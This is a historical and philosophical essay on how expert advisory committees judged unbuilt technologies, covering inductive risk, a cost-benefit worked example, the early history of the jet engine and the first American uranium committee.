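# How Scientific Advisory Bodies Judged Technologies That Did Not Yet Exist

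## What advisers are asked, and the two ways they can be wrong

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts whom a government or scientific society asks for a judgement, usually without giving them power to act on it. Over the past century such bodies have judged technologies that nobody had yet built, or that existed only in crude form: the jet engine, the atomic and hydrogen bombs, laser weapons, machine translation, gene splicing and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Some of their judgements held up. In other cases they delayed a technology that rivals went on to build, or warned of dangers that never materialised.

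The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) defines an advisory committee as any committee, board, panel, task force or similar group that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Its function is "advisory only", and the responsible official decides. When a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the President has a year to give Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The legal term is narrower than the ordinary one because it excludes committees created by the National Academy of Sciences, which produced some of the best-known American reports on future technologies. Advice is kept separate from decisions because the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making* is right that scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision.

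Officials ask for advice before there is a working machine to test because a rival may build one first, and because a large programme may need years of funding before it yields anything. Another reason is Collingridge's dilemma, named after the technology scholar David Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates it: early on, people know too little about a technology's effects to manage them, and by the time they know enough, groups with an interest in the technology obstruct efforts to control it. Early advice is an attempt to learn a little more while officials still have a choice.

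### Several questions in one

The question "will it work?" usually combines several questions that call for different experts. One is whether the technology is possible in principle, meaning that no known law of nature rules it out. Another is whether it is feasible in practice, meaning that people could build it with materials, money, skill and time they can obtain. A space elevator, a cable that would run from the ground far into space and carry cargo up without rockets, is possible in principle. It is not currently feasible in practice, because nobody can make a material strong and light enough in the necessary length.

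Date and cost are separate questions. The date depends partly on how much somebody spends, which the advisers' report will often influence, so a panel that predicts slow progress can help cause it. Advisers may also have to judge what the technology would do. For a space elevator, it is easier to predict cheaper launches than to predict who would control the cable. Physics can't settle whether to pursue a technology, because that depends on what else the money could buy and how much people want the result.

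Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that his examples mixed questions that the institutions of science could never answer with questions that nobody can answer yet. The difference matters here because more work usually reduces the doubt about whether an unbuilt machine will run, but may never settle how a society will use it.

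Officials can go wrong when they mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. When the American government first took advice on uranium in 1939, an atomic bomb was arguably possible in principle but a long way from feasible in practice, and an official who heard only one of those judgments would have been misled. The biologists who called for a moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 already knew that the technique worked, but were unsure whether its products would be safe.

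### Evidence about things that do not exist

Advisers who have no machine to test must rely on substitutes, and the strongest of these is calculation from established theory. It can settle a question permanently, as when the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, whatever its design. A favourable calculation is less conclusive because it covers only the effects that somebody thought to include, at the values they assumed. It is also limited to one assumed design, which the advisers use to judge the whole idea. Unfavourable calculations are limited to the assumed design too, unless they rest on a general law. Showing that one kind of engine would be too heavy to fly does not settle whether another kind would be.

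Small-scale experiments fill some of the gaps. A bench test can show that an effect is real and measure a quantity that was only a guess in the calculation. It gives much less information about heat, wear, cost or reliability at full size. Negative results need particular care. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses a cancer study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, in which 50 female rats received each dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have a significantly higher tumour rate than rats given none. But a sample of 50 could not have revealed a rise of one percentage point, so the apparent safe dose might only mark the limit of what the study could detect. Likewise, an experimental device may show no effect because it is too small or its instruments are too coarse.

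Extrapolating from existing machines can give a fair idea of next year's cost or speed as long as the next machine resembles the last, but it is hard to know when the resemblance ends. Smith and Stern, writing about climate models, wanted every scientific extrapolation to include "a quantitative estimate of the chance of its own irrelevance" (quoted in Curry 2011, *Smith and Stern on uncertainty in science*). For technology, an obvious source of irrelevance is a change of design. For example, a trend fitted to the speeds of propeller aircraft can't be used to predict the speeds of aircraft without propellers.

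Finally, a panel can state odds. An expert's probability draws on experience that nobody has written down, and it expresses doubt in a form that officials can weigh against costs. But it adds no new observations. Ten experts may agree only because they have all read the same calculation, in which case their agreement is worth little more than the calculation. A figure such as 15 per cent can also make a hunch look firmer than it is.

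A panel's evidential standard is how much of this evidence it requires before it accepts a claim. If only a working machine can meet the standard, the panel will reject every technology that does not yet exist, including the good ones.

### Missed possibilities and false alarms

A panel can be wrong in two ways. It can miss a possibility (a false negative) by dismissing or postponing a technology that then arrives, or it can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by expecting a technology or a danger that does not arrive. Douglas points out that, for any given test, one can only trade one kind of error for the other. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Reducing both takes a better test, which costs money. A two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

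Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence alone cannot determine where a panel should set its standard. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner added that he would like to know how high a probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread. He also wanted to know whether they had considered the problem in those terms at all. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive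 risk".

Three years after Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus, and that probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. A scientist who declares the batch acceptable or unacceptable will therefore serve either the physician or the veterinarian badly. Jeffrey thought it better to give both the same probability and let each consider how bad a mistake would be. On this view, an advisory body should report the odds on a new technology and let the officials who will answer for any mistake weigh its consequences.

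Rudner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that a scientist who states the probability of a hypothesis has already accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Douglas has a more practical reply, which is stronger for technologies nobody has built. By the time a probability reaches an official, scientists have made many choices that could have gone either way. In the dioxin study, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for reports in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven experts, had to settle the classifications by majority vote. Someone who calls every borderline growth harmless makes the chemical look safer, and the official who receives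 the final figure cannot see that choice. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative, so scientists bear some responsibility for the predictable results of their errors. An advisory panel makes similar choices when it assumes a design, sets aside an odd measurement, or decides which options to put before a minister.

Philosophers still dispute how much of Jeffrey's position survives. Steele (2012) argues in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* that science advisers in particular cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons that include the form in which they have to communicate their results. Gregor Betz, whose view is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, thinks they largely can if they express their uncertainty carefully enough, on a scale from purely qualitative judgement to exact probabilities.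 The encyclopedia notes that this does not address choices made earlier. *A consequence oriented critique of the argument from inductive risk* warns that if scientists and policymakers both allow for the consequences, the decision is liable to be skewed. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and the audience is unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result.

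Advice on an unbuilt technology will seldom meet those conditions. Jeffrey's rule still seems the better place for a panel to start, because an official can correct for a value judgement only if it is visible. The panel can state its odds, along with the assumed design and the doubtful judgements behind them, and keep any recommendation separate. Wording needs care too. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, would judge advice by the belief it produces, so an adviser who is 70 per cent confident should say whatever leaves the policymaker about 70 per cent confident. They admit that their rule seems to permit lies, or even require them, when a lie would produce the intended belief. But a physicist may say "remote" to mean one chance in fifty and a minister may take it to mean "never", and their rule rightly counts that as a failure.

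### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the costs matter. Suppose that missing a certain technology would cost a country 1,000 units, a small inquiry into it would cost 1, and a full construction programme would cost 100. If the technology has a probability *p* of working, doing nothing carries an expected loss of *p* × 1,000. The inquiry is therefore worth making if *p* is above 1 in 1,000, but the construction programme needs a *p* above 1 in 10.

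If the panel puts the odds at 1 in 50, they are far above the minimum that would justify an inquiry and far below the minimum that would justify construction. A panel that reports only "not worth pursuing" has then given good advice about the programme but bad advice about the inquiry, and the official may not notice that these were two separate decisions. Jeffrey did a very similar calculation "for amusement" about Socrates, who defends the search for knowledge against a sceptic in Plato's *Meno*. Jeffrey found that if knowledge is worth 1,000, it is rational to inquire even when the chance of success is as low as .001.

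This calculation slightly overstates the value of an inquiry, because the country must still spend 100 on building if the result is favourable. With a perfectly reliable test, that raises the threshold only slightly, to 1 in 900. An unreliable test raises it much further. Suppose the inquiry gives a favourable result for nine in ten technologies that would work, and also for one in ten that would not. Starting from odds of 1 in 1,000, a favourable result would lift the probability to less than 1 in 100. That is still too low to justify construction, so the inquiry could not change the decision and the money spent on it would be wasted. With this test, an inquiry is worth its cost only if the starting odds are better than about 1 in 75.

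At 1 in 50, the test is worthwhile. Building at once would lose 80 units on average, while testing first and building only on a favourable result would gain about 5. A favourable result would raise the probability to a little over 15 per cent, which is enough to justify building. Paying for a limited test and deciding on the larger commitment after seeing the result is called staged inquiry. Jeffrey remarked of a skater on doubtful ice that "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way", but governments considering a new technology can quite often make a limited commitment first.

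A panel may refuse to give any odds. For cases in which nobody can defend a probability, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example, the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of 1,000. The worst outcome of testing first is a loss of 1,001, which occurs if the unreliable test gives an unfavourable result for a technology that would have worked. Building at once can never lose more than 100, so under Wald's rule the government should start building immediately, even if the technology has only one chance in a million of working. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he allowed that some situations may warrant it. Even rough odds are therefore worth having in advisory work.

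The figure of 1,000 is as uncertain as the probability, and it is less a matter for physicists. It may be much higher if a rival is working on the same technology. If the technology would do harm, missing it may cause no loss, or may leave the country better off.

### Hindsight and the selection of cases

People remember the expert who declared a machine impossible shortly before somebody built it, but not the experts who correctly turned down machines that never worked. Suppose panels rejected 100 proposals and were right about 95. The anecdotes would come from the five mistakes, and a reader who knew only those would conclude that panels are nearly always wrong. Famous cases can show how a judgement failed, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has counted the other cases.

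Some mistakes are never discovered. If a rejection ends all funding and no other country takes up the idea, a technology that would have worked is never built, and the panel appears to have been right. Wrong rejections are discovered mostly where someone ignored the advice or never received it. False alarms can also be hard to identify, because when a predicted danger doesn't occur, the prediction may have been wrong or the precautions it prompted may have worked.

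Knowing the outcome also distorts our view of what advisers could have known. Once a device exists, the early paper that pointed towards it stands out, while the many papers that made equally confident claims but led nowhere are forgotten. A fair reader has to ask what the advisers could have read at the time, and what other work looked just as promising.

Even a good forecaster will get some outcomes wrong. Blessenohl and Sarikaya describe one measure of accuracy that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. If a panel gives each of ten proposals a 10 per cent chance and one succeeds, its average penalty is 0.09. The penalty would have been 0.10 if the panel had given every proposal no chance, and 0.25 if it had given them all even odds. The 10 per cent forecast is the most accurate of the three, but the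 panel will still have to explain why it thought the successful proposal unlikely. Although the penalties of 0.09 and 0.10 are close, the two forecasts lead to very different decisions. With the costs in the worked example, a 10 per cent chance justifies an inquiry into all ten proposals, while a zero chance justifies no inquiries.

Whether a judgement was sound is a separate question from whether it came true. A sound judgement used the evidence available at the time, answered the question the official had asked, and claimed no more confidence than the evidence justified. A lucky one reached the right answer through bad reasoning, as when a panel rejects a machine because of an arithmetic error and the machine later fails because no suitable alloy is available. Readers can often check this in the written record, because panels give reasons. If a technology failed for the reason its critics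 gave, they deserve credit for their reasoning as well as their verdict. If it succeeded through a design they had never considered, their calculations may have been correct, and their mistake was to assume that ruling out one design ruled out the technology.

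## The jet engine, 1923 to 1941

Between 1923 and 1941, expert advisers in the United States and Britain repeatedly concluded that jet engines had no practical future in aircraft. A jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939 and another in Britain in 1941. The advisers' calculations were mostly correct for a particular engine at particular speeds, but they or their readers then applied the results to jet propulsion in general.

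### How a jet differs from a propeller

A piston engine burns fuel in separate bursts inside cylinders, driving pistons that turn a propeller. The propeller pushes a broad stream of air backwards, and the reaction pushes the aircraft forwards. A turbojet has no pistons or propeller. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas turns a turbine, a wheel of blades on the same shaft as the compressor. The turbine takes only enough energy from the gas to keep the compressor turning, and the gas then leaves through a nozzle as a fast, narrow jet.

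Propellers and jet engines both push air backwards, and much of the difference in their fuel use comes from how fast they push it. If an aircraft flies at speed *u* and each second sends a mass *m* of air backwards at speed *v* relative to itself, the thrust is *m*(*v* − *u*) and the useful power is *m*(*v* − *u*)*u*. The air left behind carries off ½*m*(*v* − *u*)² as wasted kinetic energy, so the useful share is 2*u*/(*u* + *v*). At a flying speed of 250 miles per hour, a propeller that sends air back at 350 uses 83 per cent of the energy, while a jet engine with an exhaust speed of 3,600 uses only 13 per cent. If the aircraft flies at 500, the jet's share rises to 24 per cent, whereas propellers lose efficiency at high speed as their tips approach the speed of sound.

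A turbojet must also produce enough power to drive its own compressor, and many engineers doubted that it could. Frank Whittle, the Royal Air Force officer who designed the first British jet engine to fly, later described their main argument in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945). They held that the available metals could not withstand gas hot enough to give the turbine a reasonable surplus of work after losses in both machines. Suppose a perfect turbine would extract 200 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both are only 70 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 140 and the compressor needs about 143, so the engine cannot keep itself running. If both are ten percentage points more efficient, the figures are 160 and 125, which leaves 35 units for propulsion.

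Engineers had tried for years to build gas turbines for the ground and the sea. *The Gas Turbine* (1927), an article in a British naval engineering journal, called the idea "extremely attractive" but described serious difficulties in making an efficient and reliable machine. Existing turbines, mostly driven by steam, worked in ships and power stations, where extra weight matters much less than in the air. An aircraft has to lift its fuel as well as its engine, so an inefficient engine both burns more fuel and adds to the weight the aircraft must carry.

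### Buckingham's calculation

In the early 1920s the US Army's Air Service asked the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to look into jet propulsion. Edgar Buckingham finished the study, *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, in March 1922, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the federal body that directed flight research, published it the following year. Buckingham wrote that the question of whether jets had any chance of practical success came up rather often, so it seemed worth examining one of the most obvious schemes.

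In that scheme an ordinary piston engine drove a piston compressor, which fed air to a combustion chamber, and the hot gas left through a nozzle. The design had no turbine. Buckingham assumed that the outside air was at sea-level pressure. He thought the compressor had to raise the air to at least seven times atmospheric pressure, because fuel use climbed steeply below that, so he dismissed the rotary compressors of his day as too weak.

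Buckingham estimated that at 250 miles per hour, the highest speed then in prospect, a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. At speeds aircraft had already reached, it would burn about five times as much. *Engines and Innovation* (Dawson, 1991), a history of NACA's engine laboratory, instead gives the fivefold figure for 250 miles per hour. Buckingham also estimated that the combined engine and compressor would weigh at least 50 percent more than an aircraft engine of the same power and have about twice as many moving parts as a simple engine. He added that a machine which took off by emitting flame at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit "would hardly be a welcome visitor at flying fields".

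He thought his fuel figures were correct to within 20 per cent or better, and he understood why the jet used so much fuel. It turned heat into motion better than any engine and propeller, but it moved too little air too fast and left most of the energy in the exhaust.

His own tables also gave reason to doubt that the result held at higher speeds. In them, the jet uses about five times as much fuel as a propeller at 200 miles per hour, but only about three times as much at 350, the highest speed he calculated. Extending his formula to 500 gives a ratio of about 2.3. Even that is too high, because he assumed that a propeller would be 70 per cent efficient at every flying speed. If the propeller lost half its efficiency at 500 miles per hour, the two would use nearly the same amount of fuel, even with a heavy piston engine inside the jet. His calculation was fairly reliable for slow aircraft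 at low altitude, but not for fast aircraft in the thin, cold air at 30,000 feet.

Buckingham concluded that he could not see "any prospect whatever that jet propulsion of the sort here considered" would become useful, even to the military. The words "of the sort here considered" limit the claim to the design he assumed. James Hansen's chapter *Exploring Unknown Technology*, from a history of NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, quotes the sentence but replaces those words with an ellipsis. It rightly attributes the mistake to Buckingham's assumptions rather than his analysis, but it lists heavy industrial turbines among those assumptions, although his report contains none.

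Buckingham's advice went further than his calculation allowed. He predicted that other ways of producing a jet would fail for the same reason. He thought the only hope was "thrust augmenters", rings around the jet that would draw in extra air and so move a larger mass more slowly. He advised that any experiments should be on these, and that nobody should build the jet itself until augmenters looked likely to work. He had calculated that an augmenter that quadrupled the thrust would change his conclusion at 250 miles per hour. He never said what flying speed would change it, though his tables nearly gave the answer.

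### A cheap test refused

NACA did follow his advice on augmenters. In 1926 and 1927 Eastman Jacobs, an aerodynamicist at Langley, and his colleague James Shoemaker tested some. They found that the augmenters increased thrust, but too little to justify the added size and weight.

At about the same time a naval supply officer, Lieutenant Sidney Vaughn, sent NACA a proposal for a gas-turbine jet. Langley's engine specialists rejected it. One of them, Carlton Kemper, pointed to the low efficiency and excessive weight of existing turbines. Jacobs was less sure. Nobody had measurements that applied to such a system, so in March 1928 he recommended "some simple tests" to measure its efficiency. Henry Reid, who ran the laboratory, sided with the engine specialists and advised against further work. He saw no theoretical advantage in any form of jet, "with the possible exception" of very fast military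 aircraft, which turned out to be the main early use of the jet engine.

The decision was easy to defend in 1928. *Exploring Unknown Technology* points out that airlines were then trying to fly reliably at 100 to 200 miles per hour, and that NACA had more urgent problems than flight at 500 miles per hour. But Jacobs had asked only for a measurement, and Reid responded as though he had asked for an engine. The refusal left NACA with no evidence except the calculation it already had. NACA's headquarters authorised three more studies of jet propulsion in the early 1930s. The Bureau of Standards, which had produced the original verdict, proposed and carried out all three, and the results agreed with Buckingham.

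Leading engine designers expected steady improvement in the engines they already made. In 1933 Roy Fedden of the Bristol Aeroplane Company published an article called "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical". He thought any replacement for the petrol engine would probably appear in cars first. When Vladimir Pavlecka, a structures specialist at the Douglas aircraft company, proposed a gas turbine in the mid-1930s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney turned it down. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) says the engineers thought it would not work and would be useless even if it did.

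In January 1939, Jacobs finally arranged for a colleague, Albert Sherman, to redo Buckingham's problem for aircraft flying at about 500 miles per hour. By April 1940 the laboratory's senior engineers, including Kemper and Reid, agreed that jets might offer a great deal of power from little machinery and were worth an experiment. The physics had not changed since 1923, but aircraft had become faster, and the new analysis took that into account.

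### Whittle, Griffith and the Air Ministry

The British government did have a gas-turbine programme. A. A. Griffith, a scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its aeronautical research laboratory, worked for many years on axial compressors, which push air straight along the shaft through rows of small blades. He wanted a turbine that would drive a propeller. Dawson describes the results as limited. In 1937 the laboratory and the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers agreed to design an engine with an axial compressor, and it flew in November 1943. Griffith was not sceptical about turbines, but he assumed his own design, which was harder to build.

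Whittle patented a turbojet in 1930, as a young pilot. His design had no propeller and used a centrifugal compressor, a single wheel that flings air outwards. Piston engines already used such wheels in their superchargers, the pumps that give an engine extra air at high altitude. Whittle saw a "curious tendency" among experts to treat the poor efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines as inevitable. He was convinced they could improve a great deal.

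He also saw that a gas turbine would work better in an aircraft than in a factory. Cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient, and the aircraft's forward speed helps compress the air before it reaches the compressor. The turbine only has to drive the compressor, because the energy left in the gas provides thrust directly. Engineers who judged the idea by ground-based turbines were extrapolating from machines that had none of these advantages.

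The Air Ministry, the department in charge of the air force, examined Whittle's proposal in 1936 and decided that the engine would never have military value, but allowed him to spend six hours a week on it. Private investors had just formed a company, Power Jets, to build the engine. When the company applied for a government research grant that October, the ministry refused. The first engine ran in 1937. It cost Power Jets about $30,000 and produced less than the 1,100 pounds of thrust that Whittle had hoped for. The government then contributed about $5,000 and let him work on the engine full time, but it also classified the project, which made it harder for Power Jets to attract investors. The government paid for an engine that could fly only after the ministry's Director of Scientific Research changed his mind in 1939.

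In Germany, Hans von Ohain, a young physicist who had not seen Whittle's patent, designed a similar engine. The aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel hired him in 1936. Von Ohain and three assistants built a demonstration engine from sheet metal in eleven months for about $20,000. An improved version powered the first turbojet flight on 27 August 1939. Heinkel and the German authorities kept the flight secret, and the engineers at Langley did not hear of it until 1944.

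Each team spent $20,000 or $30,000 to build an engine that could test the disputed efficiency of compressors and turbines. This was staged inquiry, but an aircraft manufacturer and a few speculative investors paid for the first stage, while the official advisers were still deciding whether the finished engine would be useful. The ministry risked almost nothing in letting Whittle try, compared with a later fighter programme, and could easily have risked a little more two or three years sooner.

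### An answer about ships, applied to aircraft

The best-known American misjudgement appeared in a June 1940 report about ships, ten months after von Ohain's engine had flown. In 1938 a naval reserve officer, Warren Noble, had sent the US Navy a glowing account of Swiss gas turbines for locomotives and power stations. The Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on whether such engines could drive its vessels. *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950) records that the committee studied the question for almost two years.

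The National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940) went to the Secretary of the Navy on 10 June. Its advice on ships was favourable and sensible. The committee recommended that the Navy build a gas turbine able to run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit and test it exhaustively on land. That December the Navy ordered a 3,500-horsepower unit for the laboratory, with no intention of putting it in a ship. Ten years later Simpson and Sawyer, both naval officers, judged that events had shown the programme to be wise.

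People now remember the committee for its verdict that the gas turbine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes" because of its weight. The panel had spent two years on ships and was badly placed to judge this, because gas turbines for ships and for aircraft are different machines. A warship's main engine has to run for years and use little fuel at cruising speed. Simpson and Sawyer put a destroyer's steam machinery at 16 pounds per horsepower. They thought that a gas turbine for everyday cruising would weigh nearly as much, once it had the heat exchangers and coolers needed to save fuel. Gas turbines derived from aircraft engines, which the Navy might use for short bursts of speed, would weigh 2 pounds per horsepower or less. They could be lighter partly because a life of only 500 hours was acceptable for an aircraft engine but not for a ship's.

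Whittle's first flight engine shows how far off the committee was. It weighed 623 pounds and gave 850 pounds of thrust. In May 1941 it powered a small Gloster aircraft at 334 miles per hour. If it produced its full thrust at that speed, it delivered the equivalent of about 760 horsepower and weighed less than one pound per horsepower. It had no propeller or gearbox, and it needed no heat exchanger because it did not have to be fuel-efficient over long distances.

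The committee cannot be blamed for not knowing about a secret German flight. But it could have said which turbine it had in mind, so that readers could ask whether an aircraft needed one like it. Nobody had to rely on the committee's aside about aircraft, since the Navy had asked about something else. The committee judged the question it had studied soundly, but missed a possibility in one it had not studied.

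### The Durand committee

In February 1941 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Corps, learned from intelligence reports that the Germans were making progress with jets and rockets. He wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who chaired NACA and was also responsible for the government's reviews of uranium research. Bush set up a Special Committee on Jet Propulsion and chose William Durand to lead it. Durand was a retired Stanford professor of 82 who had made his name with systematic tests of propellers.

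Bush wanted "men of independent background". He and Rear Admiral John Towers, the Navy's head of aeronautics, agreed to exclude people who worked on conventional engines, so Pratt & Whitney, Wright Aeronautical and Allison, which built the country's piston engines, had no seats. The industrial members came from Allis-Chalmers, Westinghouse and the steam-turbine division of General Electric. The other members were academic turbine experts, officers from both services and Hugh Dryden of the Bureau of Standards.

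Historians give two reasons for leaving out the engine makers. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) reports that the Air Corps thought them too busy with war production to take on development contracts. Dawson says the steam-turbine firms had just as much war work. She thinks Bush left the engine makers off the committee because they had a stake in the engines they already sold. Her explanation fits the letters between Bush and Towers better, although the Air Corps may have had its own reason for its choice of contractors. Suspicion of the engine makers was not entirely fair, since Pratt & Whitney was already supporting a jet design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wright Aeronautical tried in 1941 to buy the American licence for Whittle's engine.

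The exclusion did keep out people who might have repeated the argument that jets would not work. Within a few months the committee had formed a panel on combining compressors and turbines, and by the autumn its three firms were preparing designs. The members knew how air behaves in a turbine. All three firms chose axial compressors, which was the right choice in the long run, since the axial type eventually displaced the centrifugal one.

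In the short run it was a disadvantage. Axial compressors were difficult to make, and vibration could break off their blades, as happened to General Electric's experimental model in 1942. The engine makers knew centrifugal compressors from their superchargers, and Dawson argues that they would probably have pressed for at least one simple design of that kind. They would also have warned the committee how hard it is to develop any new aircraft engine. Of the three projects, only Westinghouse's turbojet flew before the war ended. Westinghouse did not keep this advantage, and Lagasse (1997), in *The Westinghouse Aviation Gas Turbine Division 1950-1960*, treats the firm's later record in jet engines as a case study in failure.

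Meanwhile, another division of General Electric, which made turbosuperchargers, was copying Whittle's engine. Arnold had seen the British work in April 1941 and arranged to bring the plans and an engine to America. Two of the copies powered a Bell aircraft in October 1942. Copying a working engine is far easier than designing one, so the comparison is imperfect. But the committee had no chance to learn from this work, because the British had insisted on secrecy. Durand could tell his members only that a British jet existed, not that it used a centrifugal compressor.

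The committee's other favourite was a project at Langley, where Jacobs was building a "ducted fan". A piston engine drove a compressor inside a long duct, and fuel burned in the air behind the compressor. Bush told Durand that he could find no flaw in the argument for the project. The design was broadly the one that Buckingham had examined and rejected in 1922, with a better compressor and a higher target speed. Jacobs showed that it could work, but it was heavy for its thrust, and the military dropped it in the spring of 1943.

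Many engineers were not convinced until they saw a jet engine run. The supercharger experts at General Electric had the British plans and a reassembled engine, yet a British engineer recalled that they would not believe it "until we pushed the button". Arnold had watched jets develop in England and was still cautious in October 1941. He wrote that in thirty years of aviation he had seen too many inventions that were supposed to revolutionise everything. He was enthusiastic but "not super-enthusiastic", and he chose to fight the war with piston engines. His caution was reasonable after so many false alarms, but it meant that the Air Corps had no jet fighter in combat when German ones began attacking American bombers.

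### Why outsiders saw it

Whittle was a pilot and von Ohain a physicist, and neither had made a career in piston engines. Historians disagree about why that helped them. Edward Constant's *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) stresses aerodynamics. Theory suggested that aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, where propellers would fail, and that compressors and turbines could become much more efficient if designers treated their blades as small wings. On this view, the inventors foresaw the failure of the piston engine and propeller and acted before it happened. *Exploring Unknown Technology* similarly credits the revolution largely to aerodynamicists.

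Dawson disagrees. She finds little evidence that Whittle or von Ohain knew more aerodynamics than the Americans, or that the coming trouble with propellers drove them to look for a new engine. She argues that the simplicity of the jet attracted them. Designers had added cylinders, superchargers and coolers to piston engines to fly faster and higher, and each addition created a new problem. People who had not spent their lives on these engines could start by asking what sort of engine would suit flight. Von Ohain supported her in a 1987 letter, attributing the early success more to the simplicity of his type of engine than to superior scientific insight. He was recalling events from fifty years earlier, but he had little reason to play down his own science.

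The careers of Griffith and Jacobs also support Dawson's view. Both knew a great deal of aerodynamics, which led them to the difficult axial compressor. But Griffith set out to drive a propeller, Jacobs kept the piston engine, and neither had a jet in the air by 1941. Constant still has a point, because Whittle's confidence that compressors and turbines could improve was a belief about aerodynamics, and without those improvements the simple engine could not have kept itself running. Aerodynamics can explain why a good engineer in 1930 might have thought a turbojet possible, but it explains less about who decided to build one.

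A third explanation is organisational. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames NACA's strategy of getting the most out of existing technology and its committee structure. The events of 1928 fit this well. A man at Langley wanted to run the test, but the laboratory's job was to improve the aircraft its customers were already flying.

An adviser in 1930 could not have used any of these explanations to decide which outsider to back. Vaughn was an outsider too, and one of Langley's reviewers thought part of Vaughn's scheme was thermodynamically impossible. By 1941 the Army, the Navy and NACA had received many jet proposals, most of them now forgotten. Pavlecka was right about the turbine and had no stake in piston engines, but he had no working engine when Whittle's flew. An adviser could not have picked out Whittle by his background, but could have asked each inventor how much the cheapest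 convincing test would cost.

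## The American Uranium Committee and its reviewers, 1939 to 1941

When Bush set up the Durand committee on jets in 1941, he was also deciding how much to spend on uranium. The American government had been taking advice on uranium since October 1939. It relied on one standing committee, then asked for three outside reviews before it committed to an atomic bomb. The reviewers predicted the date of the bomb well but were very wrong about its cost. Critics complained at the time that the standing committee was far too slow to find out whether a bomb was possible.

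### A committee and $6,000

In fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the process continues as a chain reaction, which might supply power if somebody could control it and might cause an explosion if it ran unchecked. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938.

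Five years before that, famous physicists had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, recalls that Ernest Rutherford called it "moonshine" in 1933, and that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr also thought it unlikely. Like Buckingham with his piston-driven jet, they had judged a whole idea by one way of carrying it out. They were thinking of machines that fired positively charged particles at nuclei, which are also positive and repel them, so only about one shot in a million hit. They were right about those machines, but neutrons have no charge and reach nuclei easily, and Enrico Fermi began bombarding elements with them in 1934.

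Physicists first approached the American government in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for Fermi to meet Navy officials. The Navy asked to be kept informed. That summer Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, Hungarian physicists who had fled to the United States, enlisted Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build a bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the President, took the letter to the White House in October. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but after a second conversation he told an aide, according to the Nuclear Museum, "This requires action!"

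Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium made up of Lyman Briggs, the head of the Bureau of Standards, as chairman, and one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. According to the government's official 1945 account, Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the committee met with Szilard, Wigner and other physicists on 21 October 1939. It reported to Roosevelt on 1 November that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possibilities. Its only important specific recommendation was to buy graphite and uranium oxide for an experiment.

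The experiment was meant to determine whether graphite could be used in a chain reaction. Neutrons split uranium more readily when they are moving slowly. Graphite slows them but also absorbs some, and the reaction would stop if it absorbed too many. Nobody had measured the absorption accurately enough to know whether it would. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials.

The sum was small, but even the people who knew most had little confidence that the work would succeed. Fermi, who was running the experiments at Columbia, thought in 1939 that there was "little proof that we were not pursuing a chimera".

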